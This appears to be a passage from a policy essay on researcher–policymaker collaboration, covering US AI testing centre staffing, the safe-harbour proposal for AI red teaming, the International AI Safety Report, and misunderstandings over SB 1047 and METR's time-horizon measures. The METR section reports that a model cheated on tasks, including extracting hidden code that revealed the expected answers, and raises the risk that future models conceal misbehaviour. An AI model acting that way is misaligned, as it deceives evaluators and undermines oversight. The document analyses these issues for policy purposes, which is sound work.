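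The alternative is to manage the conflict of interest. NIST's job notice requires new staff to file a financial disclosure within 30 days and then every year. They could also sell their shares, as the chair of Britain's institute did, and take no part in testing their former employer's models. These measures work better for an ordinary tester than for a director. Burns could have left the tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to a deputy, but he would still have set priorities and budgets that affected both companies and their competitors.

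Conflicts of interest are easier to manage when the centre publishes its methods and results, because outside researchers can then look for signs that it treated one company's model more gently than another's. Disclosure forms don't allow this check, since they are confidential and show only what a person owns or owes. The halt to publishing therefore weakens the case for hiring people from AI companies, even though the centre needs them as much as before.

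Kratsios favours short "tours of duty". He told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needed enough money to attract talented people for a limited time, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The job notice allows appointments of up to four years. A researcher who wouldn't accept lower pay for a whole career may accept it for two years. Each new arrival also brings recent knowledge of how companies build models.

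The serious drawback of short tours is that a tester who expects to return to industry has a reason not to offend a future employer. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company whose models they tested would reduce this problem but put some candidates off. A stricter rule makes more sense for the director, who can't avoid decisions about any company. Short tours also depend on permanent colleagues who can keep the tests comparable from year to year and remember what officials did with the last set of results. NIST's career measurement scientists could do that job while company researchers come and go.

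### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. The Associated Press says this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The British institute's budget of £66 million fits the Associated Press figure better. Transformer's figure would be right only if a pound were worth less than a dollar, unless Transformer counted the money differently.

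Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, has also sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment in committee for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The former official writing in Just Security suggests $60 million, which would pay for regular tests of Chinese models.

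The bill had not become law by late July, when Obernolte and Kratsios discussed the centre's funding at the hearing, and there appears to have been no vote on it since. In November the centre was still running on $10 million. A law would make it harder for a president to close the centre but, as with Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, would not guarantee it any money.

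## Papers written jointly by technical and policy authors

Researchers and policy analysts can write a paper together without anyone changing jobs, which makes it a far cheaper way to pair them than a government institute. The paper's author list is a public record of who worked together, but it rarely shows who wrote which part or where they disagreed.

### How a workshop became a report

In February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might misuse AI. A 100-page report that grew out of the workshop, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), followed a year later.

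On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave background talks, and small groups then discussed threats and possible defences. Participants could repeat what they heard, but not who said it. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and practical, to help the writers decide what to concentrate on. The vote gave people who would not be writing chapters some say in what the report covered. Brundage, Avin and others then sent a draft to all the attendees and to more outside experts.

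The report has 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Sixteen of them are on the list of 36 workshop participants, so the other ten joined later. Two of those ten, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, worked for the security company Endgame and had studied how malicious software can evade machine learning detectors. The policy side included two analysts from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the Yale legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. None of the authors or listed participants listed a government employer.

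The report by Brundage and colleagues makes four recommendations, the first of which is that policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers. As an example of what can go wrong, it cites the European Union's data protection regulation, which is hard to interpret and apply to machine learning. The other three are that researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, that the field should borrow good habits from computer security, and that more kinds of people should join the discussion.

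Hardly anyone could object to these four recommendations. The report puts its more specific ideas as questions, such as whether chips could have built-in features that prevent copying or help auditors. (Brundage and Avin returned to chips when they helped write the 2024 paper on computing power.) The authors admit to "many disagreements" among themselves but don't list them, and argue that disagreement should not stop anyone from taking precautions now. This is fair for such mild recommendations, but a policymaker can't tell whether half the authors would oppose, say, a security review of research before publication.

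Three of the authors worked for OpenAI, and two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The authors suggested that a developer could let customers use a model through its own service without giving them the technical details. Both companies later sold their models this way. The arrangement can make misuse harder, but it also protects a company's trade secrets, and the authors warned against using fears of misuse to excuse secrecy whose real purpose is commercial.

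### A safe harbour for testing AI models

Another of the 2018 questions was whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting flaws in confidence, as software already had. Six years later, many researchers were unsure whether they could safely look for flaws at all. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to protect them. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

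The legal risk begins with the companies' terms of service, which prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws. A tester has to try to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it to help with fraud, and a company may not be able to tell the tester from a fraudster. The company can close the tester's account or sue.

Two American laws add risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is aimed at hackers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing digital locks such as encryption. People who look for security holes in ordinary software have some protection, since the Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But a researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice may not be protected, because that is not a security hole.

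The technical authors described how this uncertainty affected research. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One author, Reid Southen, had co-written the article that the paper cites on these suspensions. Because researchers also need their accounts for other work, many waited for somebody else to go first. Some might choose milder tests, such as ones that produce text instead of disturbing pictures, or tell only close contacts what they had found. There was also a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes.

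This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researcher's account, and it could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualified. A lawyer working alone might have overlooked account suspensions, which the legal promise does not prevent, and an engineer might not have realised that some uses of an account could still be illegal.

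The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* would require researchers, in return, to protect privacy and not harm users or disrupt the company's business. The company would have to keep its commitments even if the research exposed it to criticism.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The Federation of American Scientists published a memo asking Congress to enable independent research. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with friendly hackers, has since launched a safe harbour for AI research, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. The safe harbour presumably protects researchers only when they test the models of companies that adopt it.

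The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office and the Justice Department both confirmed the gap in legal protection. But the Copyright Office did not grant an exemption, so someone who bypasses encryption to study anything other than security probably still violates section 1201.

Longpre, Kapoor and others published a sequel in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reports, company reporting schemes that cover more than security, and a way to share each report with every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

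### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Governments set up the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. More than 100 experts contributed to the next, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

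The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains drafting rules that give scientists control of the text and governments a right to comment on it.

| Role | Who appoints them | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The British government | Final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording |
| Writers | The chair | Draft the report |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Advise the writers and comment on drafts |
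| Expert Advisory Panel | National governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comment on drafts, and can have objections noted |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec AI institute | Collects comments, coordinates edits and advises on making the report suitable for policymakers |

A government's comment goes through several stages:

1. Outside specialists review early drafts, which the writers then combine.
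2. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on the combined draft.
3. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.
4. The writers and the chair make the changes they consider appropriate.
5. If panel members still disagree, the chair decides. A member who objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The governments' nominees come from varied backgrounds. In 2025 the United States nominated Saif Khan, the chip supply chain expert at the Commerce Department, while South Korea nominated an engineering professor and Japan nominated someone from Sony. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the research funder Research Ireland, described himself as a conduit to his country's AI experts. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on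 the panel, nominees are also supposed to promote the findings at home, so they may teach other officials what they learned from the drafts.

### Where the objections went

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has an appendix with two differing views, both from Seoighe. He thought the report's tone was so negative that policymakers might conclude that nothing they did would help. He also wanted future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and to discuss human rights assessments.

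Neither full report lists such an appendix in its table of contents. Panel members may have settled their differences during drafting, or their objections may be in footnotes. The 2025 report says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but a reader can't tell from this whether, for instance, the economists disagreed with the computer scientists about jobs.

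The reports warn readers not to treat the people listed as supporters. The 2026 disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This is honest, but it makes it harder to say what 100 names add to the 33 people who wrote the report.

People often suspect that writers soften joint reports to keep everyone on board. No government can veto a sentence in the 2026 report, but it can refuse to support the final version. The report does not list the United States among the countries represented on its panel. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post that relays press coverage, reports that the US government commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Any softening meant to keep US support therefore failed.

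The report's clearest compromise is its rule against policy recommendations. The rule lets countries with opposite policies nominate people to the same panel, but the report gives a minister much less direction than a memo written for a single decision-maker would. Bengio, who chairs the report, handles this by keeping that role separate from his work as a researcher. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued for an international agreement as a researcher, not as the report's chair.

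The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a different system for the United Nations' scientific panel, with two-thirds votes on wording and published notes of dissent. Voting would stop one chair from deciding the final wording, but a sentence that two-thirds of a large group can accept may well be vaguer than one Bengio would approve.

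Other critics have focused on what the report covers. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, credited it with achieving a lot quickly, but noted its narrow scope, limited range of participants and short mandate. The mandate is now longer, but the 2026 report narrowed the scope further by dropping the 2025 report's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues answer that the UN's panel can cover the wider concerns.

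### Companies as authors, reviewers and outsiders

Companies can comment on the Safety Report but not write it. Eighteen companies and other industry bodies reviewed the 2026 draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and no writer listed any of those five as an employer. The 2025 list notes that Pascale Fung served as a senior adviser only before she joined Meta. This arrangement lets the writers learn from companies without giving them control of the text. But the acknowledgements name the reviewers without showing what each company wanted to change, so outsiders can't check how much influence the companies had.

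The safe harbour paper had no authors from the companies whose rules it criticised, which made it more independent but left some guesswork. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies sometimes ignored applications for research access, and suggested that too few employees were available to process them. Someone who worked on one of these access programmes could have told them whether that was the reason.

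### Who gets the credit

People from different fields can interpret the same author list differently. In machine learning, the author listed last is usually the senior researcher who supervised the paper. The 2018 report lists its authors in order of contribution, so Dario Amodei, who is listed last, contributed least. A machine learning researcher who missed the note about the order could easily think Amodei had led the project.

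The safe harbour paper seems to follow the machine learning custom, with Shayne Longpre first and a note giving Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman equal credit after him. The first five and last three authors wrote the post that announced the paper, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues), and were probably the core team. Several of the 15 authors in the middle had found flaws that the paper uses as evidence. Zheng-Xin Yong, for example, had studied how models' safeguards fail in languages with little training data. The authors say their expertise includes law, but they list universities without departments, so their affiliations don't show who the lawyers were.

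The two professions also need different publications. A machine learning researcher's career depends heavily on conference papers, which few legislative aides will read. The safe harbour team therefore published its argument several times. It appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference as *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), and Longpre (2024) mentions in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that the organisers chose it for a talk. Stanford published a policy brief, and the Knight Institute's version set out the legal side. Publishing several versions is extra work, but it lets the team reach policy readers without giving up the papers that researchers' careers depend on.

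Writers of the Safety Report get worse terms. They receive "shared credit" under its rules, and the British government owns the copyright. A young academic would probably gain more as first author of a conference paper than as one of 33 writers on a government publication. Bengio's website lists *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) under three names and "et al." News coverage can shorten a list further. MSSP Alert attributed the safe harbour paper to MIT, though its authors came from 13 institutions.

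### Who worked together again

The table below compares contributor lists to count how many people contributed to more than one work. It covers the works in this section, the 2024 paper on computing power, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a meeting on AI safety in May 2026. Affiliations distinguish people who share a name. For example, the Yi Zeng who co-wrote the safe harbour paper was at Virginia Tech and is not the Yi Zeng whom China nominated to the Safety Report's panel. The counts are minimums, since the same people may have written other papers together.

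| Earlier group | Later work | People in both |
|---|---|---|
| 26 authors of the malicious use report | 2024 paper on computing power | 3 |
| 26 authors of the malicious use report | 2026 Safety Report | 5, all as informal reviewers |
| 23 authors of the safe harbour paper | 2025 Safety Report | 5: three writers and two senior advisers |
| 28 members of the 2025 Safety Report's writing group | Writers of the 2026 Safety Report | 13 |
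| 8 British staff in the 2025 Safety Report's secretariat | Secretariat of the 2026 Safety Report | 3 |
| Chair, writers and senior advisers of the 2025 Safety Report | Steering committee and lead writers of the Singapore Consensus | 7 |

The three people in the first row are Brundage, Avin and Haydn Belfield, who was Avin's colleague in Cambridge. Two of them had run the workshop, so the connection seems to have lasted mainly among the organisers. Reviewing a draft is much weaker evidence of collaboration than writing one, because reviewers may never speak to each other.

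The 13 returning writers are better evidence, though Bengio appointed the team both times, so they may not have chosen to work together again. He also kept people working between the yearly reports, and many of the 2026 writers had contributed to two short updates, one on capabilities (*International AI Safety Report 2025*; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and one on safeguards a month later.

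Most of the people who appear more than once in the table are researchers and policy analysts. Civil servants help produce the Safety Report through its secretariat and panel, so they don't appear in a count of authors. An official is more prominent in the Singapore Consensus, where Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority sits on the steering committee with Bengio and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group.

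The Safety Report still depends on one government for most of its secretariat staff. Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025). In February 2026, nine of the secretariat's 14 members came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

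## Misunderstandings that recur between the two professions

Most researchers and policy practitioners know each other only through documents, so they cannot ask what a word means as co-authors can, and some misunderstandings recur. The two sides use the same word for different things, quote a number without the conditions under which it holds, interpret "likely" differently, or disagree about whether to wait for more evidence.

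### What counts as AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues compared AI researchers' definitions of AI with definitions in policy documents. They surveyed researchers twice, mainly through mailing lists. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote a definition, and 13 of those 18 (72%) described AI by how well a program reasons or completes a task, without comparing it to a person. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose among ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one of this kind.

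The team then examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the rest, 57% of the definitions compared AI to human thought or behaviour.

Researchers and officials can differ on what counts as AI, and this can affect what a law covers. In one survey, 80% of the researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, but earlier work in Seattle had found that government employees did not consider them AI. An official who pictures AI as something like a person could easily leave plate readers out of a law.

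The gap is smaller than it seems, since about a third of the researchers in the second survey preferred a human-like definition. Some of the documents classed as policy came from companies such as Microsoft, and the comparison predates ChatGPT.

As a remedy, Krafft and colleagues recommend the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers license-plate readers and doesn't compare machines with people. But California's legislators ran into trouble when they used similar wording to define something else.

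### Who thought "covered model" covered what

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put safety duties on the developers of "covered models". As of June 2024, these were models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, or models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill defined an AI model as a "system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

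Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on how to train language models, distinguishes models from systems in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). A model, such as GPT-4o, is a list of numbers and a short program, while a system, such as ChatGPT, connects the model to its users. Howard argued that a base model, which took nearly all the training compute, only predicts missing words and doesn't influence any environment until somebody builds a system around it.

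The staff of the California State Assembly's privacy committee thought "covered model" was defined by size and cost. Their analysis describes covered models as ones trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as any model that existed at the time. I suspect a court would have agreed with the staff, because Howard's reading would have made the bill nearly pointless.

Howard was right that the wording was odd, though, and the committee helped him find out why. Howard (2024) writes in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* that the committee sent him a document showing that the definition combined several older ones, all written for systems.

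The two sides independently found that a small amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour without coming close to creating a new covered model under the bill, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the result. The staff compared the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that can start to change a model's behaviour with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for training GPT-4, which is about 65 million times as many. Howard gave the example of a Chinese model that stopped repeating the government's line on Taiwan after fine-tuning that took about 0.03% of the original training time.

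Drafters could plausibly catch such problems by testing a definition on examples before arguing about its wording, though this remedy is untested. The researchers in Krafft's study disagreed about how to define AI but mostly agreed on which of the six technologies were AI, though they were divided on the robot vacuum cleaner. For SB 1047, the examples could have included a base model, ChatGPT and a cheap fine-tune.

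### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) published three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three are estimates of its "time horizon", a measure that METR introduced in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

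1. METR estimates how long each of more than 100 tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them.
2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The time horizon is the point on the curve where the model succeeds half the time.

A time horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11 hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any 11-hour job, since the test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

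GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Suppose that in ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 70% and its time horizon is probably above 16 hours. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds in three of six, which puts its time horizon at about 16 hours.

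| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

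Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gave the scoring conditions, and converted the largest figure into "nearly seven full-time human work weeks". An official could easily remember the seven weeks and forget the conditions. A briefing might put it this way:

METR could not reliably measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because the model often cheated. If cheating counts as failure, METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours (plausible range 5 to 40). If cheating counts as success, the figure is too high for the test to measure. METR believes, based on other evidence, that the model is not far ahead of its best competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

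An official deciding whether to use the model might reasonably ask why anyone would measure success at only 50%. Higher reliability is much harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. The briefing should therefore warn the official not to treat 11 hours as a length of task the model can do dependably.

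### How likely is "likely"?

METR also expressed some of its concerns without numbers. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, which it called "especially plausible". One official might read that phrase as a 30% chance and another as 80%.

Such differences can go unnoticed because each reader is fairly consistent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that people tend to give a word like "likely" the same meaning each time but differ widely from one another. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66 to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO. American intelligence agencies use 55 to 80%. A 62% chance is "likely" to NATO and to an American intelligence analyst, but not to a climate scientist who follows the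 panel's scale.

The seriousness of an event can change what people mean by "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described setting off an avalanche. One possible reason is that even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high. Researchers who warn about AI catastrophes may use the word in the same way, and an official who reads it as 70% would then badly overestimate the probability they meant.

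Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether adding numbers to phrases such as "very likely" helps readers interpret them. They showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". They randomly assigned each person to see the phrases alone, with a link to a table of official numerical ranges, with the range in a box that appeared when the mouse pointer was over the phrase, or with the range in brackets after the phrase. Participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers meant.

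The team scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the score is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| Link to a table | 39% |
| Box under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| Range in brackets | 66% |

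The link did little because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it. A glossary at the back of an AI report will probably do no better. Brackets worked best, but the experiment partly tested whether people could repeat a range they had just read. It didn't test whether they made better decisions, and the participants were volunteers from the public, mostly Australians.

Experts often resist giving numbers because they fear looking more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts objected at first to writing "very unlikely (1/10)", but got used to it over several years. A researcher who can't defend "40%" may still be able to defend "20 to 50%". The estimate also has to specify the event and the date, because "likely (60 to 80%) to be dangerous" leaves unclear what would happen and when.

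### When the decision can't wait

Garrett heard at the Royal Society's Pairing Scheme that research can arrive too late for a policymaker's decision and may also not address their question. Even a fairly quick test can take too long for an official who has to decide within days. METR says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks.

A researcher may think it irresponsible to give advice before the evidence is firm. But the official has to decide anyway, and will do so without the researcher if necessary. The official may also need the answer to a narrower question. Suppose that in early July 2026 a department must decide by the 10th whether its programmers may use GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't need to know the model's exact time horizon, and a researcher could advise it as follows:

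| Part of the advice | Example |
|---|---|
| What is known now | The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software |
| What to do by 10 July | Allow it for drafts, but have a programmer check all the code, using tests the model can't see |
| What would change the advice | No cheating in 50 of the department's own tasks would support lighter checks. Hiding a failure even once would be a reason to stop |
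| When | The trial ends on 30 September, and the department decides again on 15 October |

Fifty tasks are enough to be useful. A model that cheats on 6% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of completing all 50 without cheating (0.94⁵⁰). If it never cheats in the trial, the researcher could say that the true rate is probably below 6%, and the official could decide whether that is low enough.

Researchers can't set a date for answering some questions. A trial that finds no cheating might also mean that the model has become better at hiding it. METR says an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The researcher should explain this to the official instead of promising an answer by October.

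A law can also allow for later evidence. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations but let a new state body revise the threshold starting in 2027, in line with scientific literature and international standards.

Policymakers, rather than researchers, are sometimes the ones who want to wait. Newsom (2024) called in his veto message for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", while the committee's analysis quoted researchers who wanted governments to act before any disaster.

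### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

Many apparent misunderstandings are conflicts between interests or values, which better explanation won't remove. The debate over SB 1047 is a good test of this claim because the bill's supporters and opponents argued in detail.

| Dispute | Could explanation settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can software developers be sued under existing law? | Yes, a lawyer can answer this |
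| Would every downloaded model need an off switch? | Mostly. The staff said no, and rewrote the clause to make this clear |
| Should the law control the release of models or their use? | No, people value openness and control differently |
| Should a model's size trigger legal duties? | Partly. Evidence helps, but somebody must decide which mistakes are worse |
| Which companies should bear the cost? | No, their interests conflict |

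The first dispute shows technical people misunderstanding the law. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies wrongly assumed nobody could sue them over software.

In the second case, the critics had a point. The committee's staff complained of "misconception" about the bill, but they rewrote its off-switch clause because it was hard to understand. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected that developers could escape the bill's duties only by vouching for a model before they had trained it. The staff understood the objection and agreed that this made no sense, but they responded by removing the exemption altogether. Every developer of a covered model would then have to comply, which was the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

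Howard's own correction, replacing "model" with "system", sounds technical but also involved a choice between values. He acknowledged that it would move responsibility from the people who release a model to those who use it, and would not stop a criminal from misusing a released model. Keeping "model" could prevent the open release of large models and leave a few companies in control of them. He called this "a values issue" and complained that no politician had openly faced the choice.

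Newsom understood what "covered model" meant in California's SB 1047. He objected that the bill regulated large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and missed small ones that might be just as dangerous. A technical briefing could have tested his claim about small models, but it couldn't have settled how much innovation to risk for a given gain in safety.

Bargaining settled some of the other disputes. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes late amendments as compromises that followed a letter from Anthropic offering support if legislators changed the bill. The next year, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for "large developers" from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation,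 a power that would have made it easier to act on new evidence.

The objection is right about the disputes that mattered most to the bill's fate. But clearing up the smaller misunderstandings had already improved the bill's text and made the remaining disagreements easier to see. Before a briefing, a mentor could ask both sides to write down what finding would change their minds. If someone names one, another test may be worth running. If a company would oppose a rule whatever the tests found, the official should ask what the rule would cost the company.
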